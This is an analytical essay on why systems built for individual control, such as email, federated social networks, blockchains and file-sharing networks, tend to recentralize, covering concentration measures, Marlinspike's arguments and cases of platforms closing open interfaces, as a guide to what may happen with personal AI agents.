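# Why decentralized systems built for individual control tend to recentralize, and what this predicts for personal AI

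## What individual control was supposed to mean, and how its loss is measured

Recentralization is the return of power over a shared computer system to one or a few operators after the system's designers tried to spread it among many. An operator is any company, group or person that runs a part of the system that other people depend on, such as a mail provider, a social media server or a cryptocurrency exchange. Email, the web, federated social networks, cryptocurrency and personal data stores all came with the promise that people could run their own part of the system, or at least choose freely who ran it for them. In most of these systems, a few operators came to do the work of running them, and often to control them too. Some people now make much the same promise about AI, proposing to give everyone a personal agent that answers only to its user.

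Disagreement over whether computers concentrate or spread power is older than the internet. *Toward a Formal Scholarly Understanding of Blockchain-Mediated Decentralization* (2020), a review of how scholars have used the word "decentralization", cites a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article that predicted information technology would concentrate power at the top of companies by the 1980s. In 1994, the scholar Skolnikoff concluded that technological change would on balance spread political power.

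Promoters of these systems like the word "sovereignty", but "individual control" is more exact. It means a person's practical ability to decide what a system does with their data, money or agent, and to keep that ability against an operator's wishes. Keeping it when the operator would prefer a different choice matters most, because any service can offer its users a page of settings.

### What each design promised

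The early internet seemed to offer an alternative to the telephone company and the newspaper. In *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols*, Schulzrinne (2021) recalls thousands of access providers in place of AT&T, tens of thousands of newsgroups in place of syndicated columnists, and mail servers that could each reliably deliver to any other. Nottingham points out in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) that nobody needed permission to connect or to launch an application. Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021) describe the underlying protocol as one that let every machine both send and receive. Ordinary users could therefore publish their own work without a publisher and write to anyone, no matter who ran that person's mail server.

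Federated social media applied email's design to posts and followers. Independently run servers exchange messages, so users of one can reach users of another. On Mastodon, the best-known example, each server stores its own users' data and sets its own moderation rules, and a shared protocol called ActivityPub connects the servers. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (2026) lists greater autonomy, transparency and resilience as the promised benefits. Users were meant to pick a server whose rules suited them and move if the rules changed.

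Bitcoin's founding paper offered payments with "no central authority". The matching promise to individuals is self-custody, or holding the secret keys to one's own cryptocurrency instead of leaving them with an exchange. *Deconstructing the Decentralization Trilemma* (2020) argues that no single malicious server can compromise everyone's security if users manage their own keys.

With a personal data store, a person keeps their data in one place under their control and grants apps access to it, instead of every app keeping its own records about them. The hope was that someone who could refuse access could also bargain over it.

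All four promises depend on the user being able to do without any particular operator.

### What "decentralized" means

One of the first definitions of "decentralized" in computer networking concerned surviving an attack, not users' rights. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) wanted a network that would let several hundred stations keep communicating after an enemy attack. He contrasted a star, where everything passes through one center, with a mesh, which he called "distributed". Between them was a hierarchy of stars with an extra link or so. He wrote that this arrangement was sometimes called "decentralized" because "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". Baran still considered it vulnerable because an enemy could cut communications by destroying a small number of nodes. He measured survival as the percentage of stations that survived an attack and stayed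 connected to the largest surviving group. The result would be the same even if one organization owned every station.

Nottingham instead defines centralization in terms of power. RFC 9518 appears in the series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards, but it gives his own views. He calls a function of the internet centralized when one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it. By implication, a function is decentralized when no single party or small group has that exclusive power. He sets aside the problem of a single machine whose failure brings down the rest, because engineers already know how to fix it by spreading the work over several components. His definition applies to individual functions rather than whole systems, so calling Bitcoin or email "decentralized" without naming the function tells a reader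 very little.

In 2017 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished three kinds of decentralization, which *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) summarizes. Architectural decentralization depends on how many computers make up the system, political decentralization on how many people or organizations control those computers, and logical decentralization on whether the system's interface and data structures form one whole or several. The sociologist Jonak notes that a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, can be highly decentralized architecturally and still be logically centralized by design, because all the computers must agree on one shared state.

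The investment firm a16z replied in *The Four Horsemen of Centralization* that "decentralization" should be used only in the political sense, since engineers could already say "redundant" or "fault tolerant" for the architectural one. The firm had a point, because according to *Defining Decentralization* (2026), writers on Bitcoin narrowed the word to mean removing a trusted third party, and later writers often used it interchangeably with distribution across machines.

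A system can have thousands of machines and one controller. Cloudflare delivers web pages for other sites from its own worldwide network, and *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by its chief executive, Prince (2025), describes how that network failed. Every few minutes, the company generates a file that helps its software recognize bots and sends it to every machine. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made the query that built the file return duplicate rows. The file normally had about 60 entries, but it now exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. For a while, each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query, so the whole network recovered and failed together. Most traffic was flowing normally again after about three hours, once engineers had restored an older file.

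By Baran's measure such a network is very hard to destroy, but one bad file stopped most of its core traffic. That was an accident, but a deliberate decision by the company would spread through the same channel. As Schulzrinne points out, Amazon could rebuild its storage service on a fully distributed design and perhaps make it more resilient, but its customers would have no more say over it than before.

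### The jobs inside a system

Control attaches to functions, and any system of this kind needs somebody to perform at least seven of them.

| Function | The work | What a sole operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Storing accounts, messages or files and keeping them reachable | Delete them, withhold them or raise the price |
| Identity | Linking a name or address to the right account | Cancel the name or point it elsewhere |
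| Discovery | Helping people find one another and find content | Bury some people and promote others |
| Moderation | Filtering spam and abuse | Silence someone everywhere at once |
| Client software | Supplying the program through which people use the system | Change what users see and can do |
| Updates | Sending new versions and settings to running machines | Alter every machine together |
| Rule-making | Deciding what the protocol allows | Rewrite the terms for everyone |

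Each of these functions can concentrate while the others stay spread out. Bluesky, a social network, is a useful example because the designers of its AT Protocol deliberately separated them. A user can keep an account on their own personal data server (PDS), choose among feeds that other people build, and subscribe to independent moderation services. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) credits this separation with giving users more ways to customize the network, but adds that the company's baseline moderation applies across all of it.

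Identity on Bluesky is even more concentrated. Every account has a permanent identifier, and a record in a single directory shows where that account's data is stored. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 66.9 million records in a download of the whole directory. A user who moves to their own server no longer depends on the company's hosting, but other people's software ordinarily still has to consult that directory to find them.

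Concentration on the web is also uneven across layers. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) examined the most popular sites in 150 countries and measured concentration separately for hosting, the servers that translate names into addresses, top-level domains such as .com, and the certificate authorities that vouch for a site's identity. Certificate authorities were far more concentrated than the other three layers, because the main browsers accept certificates from only a handful of them.

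Rule-making is probably the function people most often forget. When Ethereum abandoned energy-hungry mining in 2022, many independent computers kept processing transactions, but the change itself needed central coordination. Nottingham says that most people see this coordination as benign, but that it is still centralized.

### Measuring concentration

All the usual measures start with a list of operators and each one's share of users, websites, coins or computing power. The simplest is the top operator's share. Economists also add up the shares of the largest three, four or five firms and call the result a concentration ratio.

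The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every operator's percentage share, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index approaches zero when very many small operators have equal shares and reaches 10,000 when one operator has 100 percent.

An HHI is easier to interpret when converted to the number of equal operators that would produce the same score, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. This works because *n* operators with equal shares would each hold 100/*n* percent, giving an HHI of 10,000/*n*. The four operators in the example have an HHI of 3,000, so they are about as concentrated as 3.3 equal operators.

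Akiwate and colleagues derive almost the same formula another way, which gives a reason for squaring the shares. They imagine an internet in which every website has its own provider, then calculate how much work it would take to turn the real distribution into that one, with sites on larger providers taking more work to move. The result is the sum of the providers' squared shares minus 1/N, where N is the number of websites, so a provider with twice another's share adds four times as much to the sum.

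American merger guidelines from 2023 treat an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Five operators of equal size have an HHI of 2,000, which is highly concentrated, while six have an HHI of about 1,667, which is moderately concentrated. Much of the writing on decentralization still uses an older cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration. Examples include *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers measure blockchains, and Are We Decentralized Yet?, a website that tracks social networks, web hosting and email. A system with an HHI of 2,000 is therefore highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but only moderately concentrated under the older cut-off.

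That website also reports the Shannon index, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. To calculate it, one multiplies each share, written as a fraction, by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. Higher values mean a more even spread, and the maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of operators. The index responds more than the HHI to changes among small operators. To see the difference, suppose the 10 percent operator in the example breaks up into ten operators with 1 percent each.

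| Measure | Shares of 40, 30, 20, 10 | Shares of 40, 30, 20 and ten of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-operator share | 40% | 40% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 2,910 |
| Equal operators implied by the HHI | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Shannon index | 1.28 | 1.51 |
| Equal operators implied by the Shannon index | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 2 |

The number of operators has more than tripled, from four to thirteen, but measures other than the Shannon index have barely changed. Ovezik and colleagues found something similar in real data from blockchains where miners compete by using computing power. The number of participants did not track how evenly they shared that power.

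The last row of the table, the Nakamoto coefficient, gives the smallest number of operators who together could control the system, usually by holding a majority. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017) and named it after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. In the example, the two largest operators hold 70 percent, so the coefficient is 2. The threshold can be lower than a majority. On today's Ethereum, a third of the coins pledged to run the network is enough to stall it. With a threshold of one third, the example's coefficient falls to 1.

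Srinivasan and Lee applied their measure to a whole system by listing its essential parts, calculating the coefficient for each and taking the lowest. Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored 1. Mining was fairly spread out on Bitcoin, but most people on each network ran the same client program, so anyone who compromised its code would have compromised the majority. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledged that the score depends on which parts are listed. Someone who considers a shared program harmless can leave it out and get a higher score, while adding "founder and spokesman" gives Ethereum a 1 because of Buterin alone. This makes the coefficient a poor basis for ranking systems, though calculating it does require writing down which parts are considered essential.

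These figures also depend on what is counted. A mining pool can be counted as one operator or as hundreds of separate miners. The website Are We Decentralized Yet? combines all the servers Bluesky runs because one company controls them. Most of the blockchain studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed did not group entities under common control, and probably overstated decentralization as a result. The website also counts monthly active users on Mastodon and similar servers but roughly everyone active since November 2023 on Bluesky, so a comparison between the two networks is only approximate.

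### Concentration is not yet control

A large share shows that many people use an operator, but whether the operator can impose terms on them depends on what they could do in response. Nottingham's examples are cloud hosting and mobile phone service, where a few big companies serve enormous numbers of customers who can still switch providers or use two at once. How much that possibility protects customers depends on switching costs, meaning everything a user loses or spends in moving.

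Cryptocurrency enthusiasts can similarly confuse wealth with control. *Decentralization* (2025), a study of the people who run blockchain computers, discusses a scholar's complaint that enthusiasts treat unequal ownership of coins as centralization. The complaint is fair for coins that carry no vote, but where holders vote on the rules in proportion to their coins, owning more coins does give them more control.

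The opposite error seems more serious, because no index will reveal it. Suppose Bluesky's accounts spread out tomorrow over a thousand equal servers. The HHI for hosting would drop to 10, which is very low, but the network would still look people up in one directory. If control is concentrated in identity, updates or rule-making, the HHI for hosting can improve year after year without users gaining any control.

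Schulzrinne asks advocates to say whether success would mean three providers instead of one, or a server in every household. A market with three equal providers would have an HHI of 3,333, which is still highly concentrated under the merger guidelines, but it might satisfy someone who only wants to be able to switch providers.

Researchers have begun applying these measures to AI. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the HHI to servers that provide tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. But a score for those servers is not enough to predict how much control people will have over their own agents, just as a score for hosting is not enough to predict how much control Bluesky users will have. To predict that, we need to know why power returned to a few operators in the older systems, whether this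 happens regularly, and whether the same causes apply to personal AI.

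## The view that people hand the work to operators

One explanation for recentralization is that most people would rather have someone else run the machines, so companies offer to do it. A company can also improve its service faster than a scattered community can revise a shared standard. The best-known advocate of this view is Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal. *Concealing for Freedom*, a book on encrypted messaging, notes that developers, trainers and advanced users widely quoted his 2016 post on the subject as a reason to centralize.

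In that post, *Reflections*, Marlinspike (writing as moxie0, 2016) explained why Signal would probably never connect to servers it did not control. Signal's protocols did not require this, he said, but he no longer believed that anyone could build a competitive federated messenger. He returned to the subject in *My first impressions of web3* (2022), after trying web3, a set of blockchain-based services whose promoters promised to decentralize the web again.

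### Two claims

Marlinspike's first claim is that people do not want to run their own servers and never will. The early web was designed on the assumption that everyone would have their own web server and mail server. He says that even nerds and software companies no longer want this. Companies that offered to run servers for people succeeded, and those that then built new features on top succeeded even more.

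Second, he claims that a protocol, which many independent programs follow, changes much more slowly than a platform, which one company controls. His main example is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Email still lacks it by default after more than 30 years, because every mail program and provider would have to adopt it. WhatsApp gave it to over a billion people with one software update. XMPP, an open messaging protocol, allows extensions, but a user sending a video cannot be sure that the recipient's program supports the video extension.

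Together the two claims explain why running a server can give a person so little control. Marlinspike said in his 2019 talk *The ecosystem is moving* that he had hosted his own email since 1996 and "wouldn't really wish it upon anybody". Nearly everyone he writes to uses Gmail, so Google has a copy of almost all his mail anyway.

### The NFT experiment

An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique blockchain entry that records who owns something, often a digital image. Storing the image on the blockchain usually costs too much, so the token contains the image's web address. Marlinspike was surprised that the standard did not require a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that would let a buyer check whether the image had changed. Anyone who controlled the web server could swap the image after the sale.

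He made an NFT that did this openly. His server chose an image based on where each request came from. The token showed one picture on the marketplace OpenSea, a different one on its rival Rarible, and a large pile-of-poo emoji when a buyer opened it in a wallet. A few days later OpenSea removed it without warning. The notice suggested that he had broken the terms of service, but he could find no term that he had violated.

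The NFT then disappeared from every wallet on his device. He still had his keys, and the blockchain still recorded the token as his. But phones and browsers cannot realistically hold a copy of the blockchain, so wallets relied on a few companies for its data. The wallet MetaMask displayed whatever NFTs OpenSea's programming interface returned for a user's address, and OpenSea now returned none for his.

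Defenders of web3 could answer that the record had survived, so anyone unhappy with OpenSea could use a service that read it differently. Marlinspike thought this underestimated the platform, because even if he built his own marketplace and listed the token there, other people's wallets would still show them OpenSea's version. In *Another Layer Of Centralization* (2022), David Rosenthal, who spent nearly two decades building and running a decentralized storage system, quotes the analyst Ben Thompson's point that people can still trade a banned NFT elsewhere, but it sells for less because there are fewer potential buyers.

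This was one token on one marketplace, and part of the problem already had a fix. *Answering Moxie's web3 piece* points out that storage networks such as IPFS identify files by their hashes, so an NFT's creator could commit to a particular image. That would have kept the image from changing, but the wallet would still have relied on OpenSea for the list of its owner's tokens.

### What Marlinspike recommends

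His first recommendation is to accept that people will not run servers and to "distribute trust without having to distribute infrastructure". A company would run the machines, and cryptography would limit how much users had to trust the company.

Signal's private groups show how this can work. A server normally needs a readable list of a group's members to check who may add people or change the title. Signal's server stores the list encrypted, and only the members have the key. When Alice wants to add Frank, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she matches one of the encrypted entries, without revealing which one. The server checks the proof and makes the change without learning who is in the group.

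An audience member at the 2019 talk objected that the method protects stored data but does not stop whoever runs the server from watching the traffic, and that Signal rented its servers from Amazon. Marlinspike replied that stored data was the place to start. Cryptography also limits what an operator can see more than what it can refuse to do. For example, Signal could still close an account, and a cryptographic proof would not have forced OpenSea to list Marlinspike's token.

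His second recommendation is to make software easier to build, which AI coding tools have since begun to do. He argues that as long as an app needs a building full of people working on it every day, it will tend to serve those people's interests. In the talk he imagined a decentralized Uber that paid its profits to drivers. If building it took that many programmers, he said, the money would go to the programmers instead.

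### Can a protocol keep up?

*An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'*, a defense of XMPP, argues that Marlinspike chose examples that suited his case. His list of frozen protocols includes HTTP, which carries web pages, but leaves out HTML, the language they are written in, which has changed enormously. XMPP had also gained extensions for mobile phones, but many programs had not adopted them because they were written by volunteers in their spare time, whereas the major browsers had paid developers. Conversations, an XMPP app with a full-time developer, won praise even from the protocol's critics.

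Marlinspike says that the slowness of protocols is not "a funding issue". Vitalik Buterin disagrees, at least about web3, and blames its shortcomings on "limited technical resources and funding" (quoted in Barrett, 2022, *Signal's Moxie Marlinspike blasts Web3*).

The most useful evidence comes from the developers of Matrix, a federated messaging network, because the same team had earlier built a centralized messaging system. In *On Privacy versus Freedom* (2020), they estimate that Matrix took about six times longer to reach the same set of features. They also say that by then they could release new features as fast as centralized competitors, though they were still working on encryption by default. This is one team's estimate, but a slowdown that large would leave volunteers far behind a company, while a well-funded project could still make progress.

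When one company can change a service quickly on its own, the changes can also hurt users. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, added optional end-to-end encryption to Instagram messages in 2023 and removed it on May 8, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. Marlinspike acknowledged in 2016 that centralized services could introduce harmful changes as easily as helpful ones, but he considered the inability to adapt worse.

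André Staltz, in *Some people want to run their own servers*, agrees that protocols change slowly but thinks that some systems should be slow to change. Signal itself depends on telephone numbers, and people can build on these because the standards hardly change.

Meta said it removed the encryption because very few people had turned it on. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, replies that it was off by default and available only in some regions, so low use was to be expected whatever people wanted. The same doubt applies to Marlinspike's first claim, because few people run servers now, but more might if servers were easier to run.

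### A fixed preference or a response to cost?

Staltz's main objection is that some people do want to run servers. He estimates that about 0.2 percent of Mastodon users host one and points out that the network would die without them. This refutes the claim that nobody wants to run a server, but much of Marlinspike's argument still holds. At that rate there is one host for every 500 users, so nearly everyone still hands the work to someone else, though they have many hosts to choose from.

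Rosenthal's objection is about the difficulty of leaving a host. In the 2019 talk, Marlinspike said that switching email providers was harder than moving from WhatsApp to Signal, because people who change their email address have to be found again by all their contacts, while people who change apps keep their phone number. In *Moxie Marlinspike On Decentralization* (2020), Rosenthal replies that an address need not belong to a service. A user can generate a pair of cryptographic keys, publish one as their identity and use the secret one to prove that a message is theirs, whichever server carries it. That would remove one drawback of federation, although contacts would still need a way to learn which server the person was using. Rosenthal otherwise shares Marlinspike's pessimism.

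In *Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds*, Gröber, Lenau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,505 people, matched to the U.S. population by age, sex and ethnicity, and estimated that at most 8.4 percent hosted their own services for private use. That included people who rented a server and managed it themselves. About half of the self-hosters ran websites. A second survey compared self-hosters with similar people who did not host. Self-hosters reported better technical skills and more often had a background in IT, but they were no more worried about privacy or security.

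If people avoided running servers mainly because they did not care who held their data, one would expect the few who did host to care more than everyone else. The skill gap suggests that difficulty keeps people out, but it is not conclusive, because hosting also teaches skills and the survey could not identify people who had tried and given up. Self-hosters were also more likely to see themselves as "makers", so some may simply enjoy the work.

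Running your own server takes real work. Rosenthal, who has run his own for decades, says it now takes far more skill than it used to because attacks are constant and the software has become much more complex. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a recent system that lets conservation groups process wildlife-camera images on their own computers. The groups still have to provide reliable power, keep a computer switched on, install updates, make backups and handle security.

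People do accept some of this work when the product is good enough. *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers"* describes a relative with no particular technical hobby who played music at a holiday gathering from a storage box at home in another state. The box is a server, though shops sell it as a place to store large files. In 2016 Marlinspike himself wrote that people might run servers if a host did something "egregious enough to make it worth the effort". This sounds more like a judgment about whether the effort is worthwhile than a fixed preference.

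The two readings lead to different predictions about what would happen if running a server became nearly effortless. If people's preference is fixed, few beyond today's enthusiasts would start, because the rest don't want to be responsible for a server at all. Marlinspike's first recommendation would then be the right one. If effort is the obstacle, use would grow as the effort fell, probably starting with jobs that a home machine does well, such as storing large videos. Email would lag, because Gmail often treats mail from home servers as spam, however good the server is. Buterin favors the effort reading. *On Building a Better Web* (2022) quotes him describing a "missing middle" between easy centralized tools and difficult decentralized ones, which he expects new cryptography to fill.

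Designers of these systems have been more cautious. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) says that a PDS for a few users can run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but predicts that most people will choose a professional host. The Matrix developers hoped to avoid the choice by putting a server inside the app. People who never wanted to run a server might use such an app without noticing that they were running one, so high uptake would not settle which reading was right. A better test would be whether people kept using the app after losing a phone and the data on it.

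Serving files on the file-sharing network Gnutella was fairly close to effortless, because the program that downloaded files could also offer them to others. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) found that almost 70 percent of users shared nothing and that the top 1 percent of sharing machines returned nearly half of all responses. *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network* (Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie, 2005) found that free riding had fallen significantly by June 2005. Sharing files with strangers is different from hosting one's own data, but the change is evidence against a fixed preference. "Never" therefore looks too strong, though nothing here suggests that most people would choose to host.

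Gnutella's programs had also begun to automatically promote machines with fast, open connections to "ultrapeers", which handled searches for the others. About one machine in eight was an ultrapeer in June 2005, which spread the work across more than a quarter of a million machines whose owners never had to volunteer. But about 95 percent of the ultrapeers ran either BearShare or LimeWire, so the power to change how they behaved was far more concentrated than the work.

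## The view that shared functions become points of control

Two programs had so much power over Gnutella because its users ran the same code. Marlinspike's argument that people do not want to run servers cannot explain this power, because the users were running the search machines themselves.

A function that others must use is a point of control, because whoever runs it can set terms. Mark Nottingham and the media scholar Nathan Schneider think many of these points are hard to avoid, because some functions need one common answer and whoever supplies it gains power. The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow and the legal scholar Tim Wu place more blame on companies that close open systems for profit, and on the laws that let them.

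### Functions that need one answer

A web address is useful only if it takes everyone to the same site. The Domain Name System, which translates names into network addresses, therefore starts from a single worldwide list called the root zone. Nottingham regards this kind of centralization as a technical necessity. Numerical network addresses must also be unique, so somebody has to track who holds each one. Two people whose computers could connect directly must still find each other first, usually through a third party. Engineers call this the rendezvous problem, and Bluesky's identity directory is one solution.

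Other functions could be spread out but may work better when only a few operators run them. Credit card processing is complex and risky, so specialists tend to do it. A large operator can also lower costs, sometimes enough to offer a service that nobody could run at a small scale. Schneider, whom Nottingham quotes, adds the political argument that the public has limited attention and can watch one institution more easily than hundreds, and that a central body may be strong enough to challenge a less accountable one. Nottingham worries most about centralization that few people consider necessary, that nobody can hold to account, or that protects a favorite from being replaced.

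If some functions will always need a common answer, decentralizing one function can move control to another. In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, Nottingham (2023) recalls that he began writing RFC 9518 hoping that standards could prevent centralization. He came to think that centralization "has a habit of popping up elsewhere".

Web encryption moved control to a new shared function, but it also reduced that control. Network operators could once put a machine between a browser and a website without either knowing, and that machine could read and change everything that passed through. HTTPS encryption largely ended this. Now the browser or the website has to choose the intermediary, which sees only basic routing information. But browsers rely on certificate authorities to tell real sites from impostors, and Akiwate and colleagues found these authorities to be the most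 concentrated layer of the web they measured. A certificate authority can refuse a site or vouch for an impostor, but it cannot read everyone's ordinary traffic.

### Federation, consensus and governance

Designers usually try to prevent centralization in one of three ways, and Nottingham finds limits to each. One is federation, which should make it easier to switch providers but does not stop a few servers from growing much larger than the rest. This happened in email, where spam filtering gives big providers power over small ones. XMPP, the open chat protocol, has a different weakness because it does not require services to federate. Many of the largest XMPP services never connected to the others, and Nottingham writes that some operators stayed separate to keep their users in a single service.

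Blockchains rely on distributed consensus among strangers, so an attacker could try to outvote everyone by creating thousands of fake participants, which is called a Sybil attack. Blockchains discourage this by requiring participants to spend computing power or pledge coins. Such a system can spread record-keeping very widely, but somebody still has to design the protocol and write the programs that most participants run.

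Voting in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) is an example. A DAO's rules run as programs on a blockchain, and holders of its tokens vote on changes. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that voting on the blockchain itself is secure but often costs too much in fees. The alternative is to vote on a centralized platform such as Snapshot, which is cheaper and easier to use. But votes there don't take effect automatically, so members lose the guarantee that made the blockchain attractive, and the DAO might ignore the result.

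Nottingham turns to governance for functions that cannot be split. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which includes representatives of users, governments and network operators, oversees the root zone. The CA/Browser Forum brings together certificate authorities and browser makers. Its members have a reason to cooperate, since a certificate authority is of little use if browsers do not accept it.

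Nottingham thinks such bodies suit only very limited functions. They take effort to set up and run, people may not accept their authority, and the interests they govern can capture them. Some critics reject ICANN and want to manage names with a blockchain instead. That would remove the committee that decides what goes on the list, but people would still have to decide the blockchain's rules. Schneider asks anyone proposing decentralization to specify which features their design would decentralize. He also recommends borrowing older political tools, such as the separation of powers.

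### Open entry and informal leaders

Jo Freeman's essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", from the early 1970s, explains why an open group can end up with unaccountable leaders. Many groups in the women's liberation movement had rejected formal leadership, but Freeman argued that they had a structure anyway. Friends who already talked to one another made the decisions, and newcomers had no way to challenge them because officially nobody was in charge. Freeman wanted groups to adopt explicit rules under which members would assign particular tasks, rotate them and hold the people doing them responsible.

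In *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure*, Wang and Zhang (2026) looked for a similar pattern in how two standards for AI agents were developed. ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for registries where agents can find one another and judge which to trust. Anyone can join the discussion, which proceeds by "rough consensus" without formal votes. Google started the other standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), and donated it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Eight companies hold the eight seats on the committee that settles A2A's disputes, and independent contributors cannot join during an 18-month startup phase.

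The study covered 4,323 posts and comments and linked people who had taken part in the same thread. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of links and approaches 1 when a few people have almost all of them. The coefficient was 0.804 for ERC-8004 and 0.779 for A2A, so open entry had not produced more equal participation.

| | ERC-8004 | A2A |
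|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute | Rough consensus, no formal vote | Committee of eight companies |
| Participants in the network | 67 | 771 |
| Gini coefficient of links | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Share of links held by the top three people | 32.3% | 14.9% |

A2A's leaders stood out more relative to the size of their group, although the last row makes ERC-8004 look much more top-heavy. Three people are 4.5 percent of ERC-8004's participants but only 0.4 percent of A2A's. The ERC-8004 sample was also small, at 142 records, but participation remained very unequal when Wang and Zhang widened it to 34 Ethereum proposals and 1,664 records.

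The study concludes that routine authority over ERC-8004 concentrates among people with the time and reputation to stay in the discussion. Somebody has to judge whether a proposal is ready, whether an objection is substantive and whether the group has reached consensus. The conclusion is plausible, but the study measured who took part, not who made those judgments. People who lose an argument can also put their own registry on Ethereum without approval. The main ERC-8004 registries went live in January 2026, while the proposal was still a draft. But a rival registry would be useful only if other agents looked in it, so agents would still need to agree on which registry to use.

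A2A's formal committee is mixed evidence for governing by rules. Outsiders can see which companies have a vote, but some important discussions take place in private meetings, and the rules keep independents off the committee.

### Closing an open system on purpose

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Wu describes a repeated cycle in American communications. Telephones, radio and film each had an open early period, then came under the control of a monopoly or a small group of companies, sometimes with the government's help. Wu saw no reason to assume the internet would be an exception.

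Doctorow argues that computers are so flexible that a programmer can usually find a way to make one service work with another, even if its owner objects. A company that wants to keep its users in therefore needs legal help, which can come from anti-hacking statutes, terms of service and copyright rules against breaking digital locks. One of Doctorow's main examples is Facebook, which, when it was small, offered people a tool that fetched their waiting messages from MySpace, then the dominant social network. Facebook later successfully sued Power Ventures, which let people view several social networks in one place. Nottingham accepts part of this argument, citing Doctorow on how large websites raised switching costs by securing legal bans on interoperability.

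Google closed Google Talk to outside servers without any lawsuit. It launched the chat service in 2005 using XMPP, and in January 2006 it let users exchange messages with people on other XMPP servers. Someone with a server at home could now chat with friends who used Gmail. In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which did not connect to outside servers. Google ended the old service's outside connections in June 2017.

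Google had this power because it had far more users than most of the servers it disconnected from, not because it controlled a shared directory. XMPP addresses work much like email addresses, and each server manages its own users' accounts. When Google disconnected, people on those smaller servers probably lost many of their contacts while most Google users lost few.

Google's motives are harder to establish. Larry Page, then its chief executive, complained in May 2013 that Microsoft had connected its own service to Google's chat without allowing the reverse. Outside servers had also been a source of spam, and XMPP was slow to adopt features that people expected on phones. These are good reasons to build a new product, but weaker reasons to drop even basic text messages to other servers. That decision seems to be the strongest reason to suspect a strategic motive.

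Twitter restricted outside developers in stages over more than a decade. Soon after its launch in 2006, it offered an open programming interface, a set of commands that let other companies' software read and publish posts. According to Techdirt's *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel, The Last Ways To Read Tweets*, the company eagerly supported these developers at first, then closed the system under commercial pressure. In 2011 it told them to stop building general-purpose apps that copied its own, and in 2012 it limited most new apps to 100,000 users. Co-founder Jack Dorsey later called the closure a mistake, and the company's attempt to return to an open protocol led to Bluesky.

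Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In January 2023 the company cut off the best-known outside apps and then changed its developer rules to forbid them. It also raised the price of API access and began requiring a login to read many posts. People without an account could still read posts through Nitter, an open-source program that displayed them without advertisements or tracking. XCancel was a popular website built on Nitter. X broke Nitter by technical means in early 2024, but Nitter returned the following year.

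On August 24, 2026, X's lawyers sent letters to both services, which then stopped operating. According to Techdirt, the lawyers accused Nitter of getting around the limits on X's interface and of using X accounts and session tokens, which keep a user logged in. They cited a Texas computer-access law and federal trademark law, and gave Nitter until the next afternoon to shut down.

Because Nitter's code was public, other people could keep running it. *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters* (The Next Web) relays a report that nearly all the popular copies had gone down within two days, except one in Singapore. *Twitter Shuts Down Nitter* (Tsai, 2026) noted twelve working copies on September 7, and Nitter's developer announced that the project would continue "following legal advice". XCancel also came back, but soon suspended its service again because of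 a new development in the legal proceedings. On September 15, *X-viewing services Nitter and XCancel shut down after threats of legal action* (Washenko, 2026) reported that both were closed. Anyone who used the code to run a public website had to consider whether X would sue.

It is unclear whether the law supports X's claims. Techdirt, in an article by a Bluesky board member, calls them baseless and notes that X lost an earlier case against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had gathered posts to study hate speech. A court dismissed that case in March 2024 and X appealed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges seemed skeptical of X's arguments.

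Nitter may be in a weaker position than companies that collect only public pages. X put many posts behind a login, so an outside reader needed an account to reach them, which makes the case look more like Power Ventures. But X may never have to prove its case. Techdirt argues that the threat of a lawsuit is enough, because a volunteer cannot afford to fight such a rich opponent. It also concedes that some recent closures, at X and elsewhere, are a response to AI companies copying data that the platforms would rather sell.

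### Accountable governance or a duty to connect

Twitter ran every important function of its service from the beginning, so outside apps always depended on its permission. Nottingham and Schneider can explain why the company was able to withdraw that permission, and Doctorow and Wu can explain its motive for doing so.

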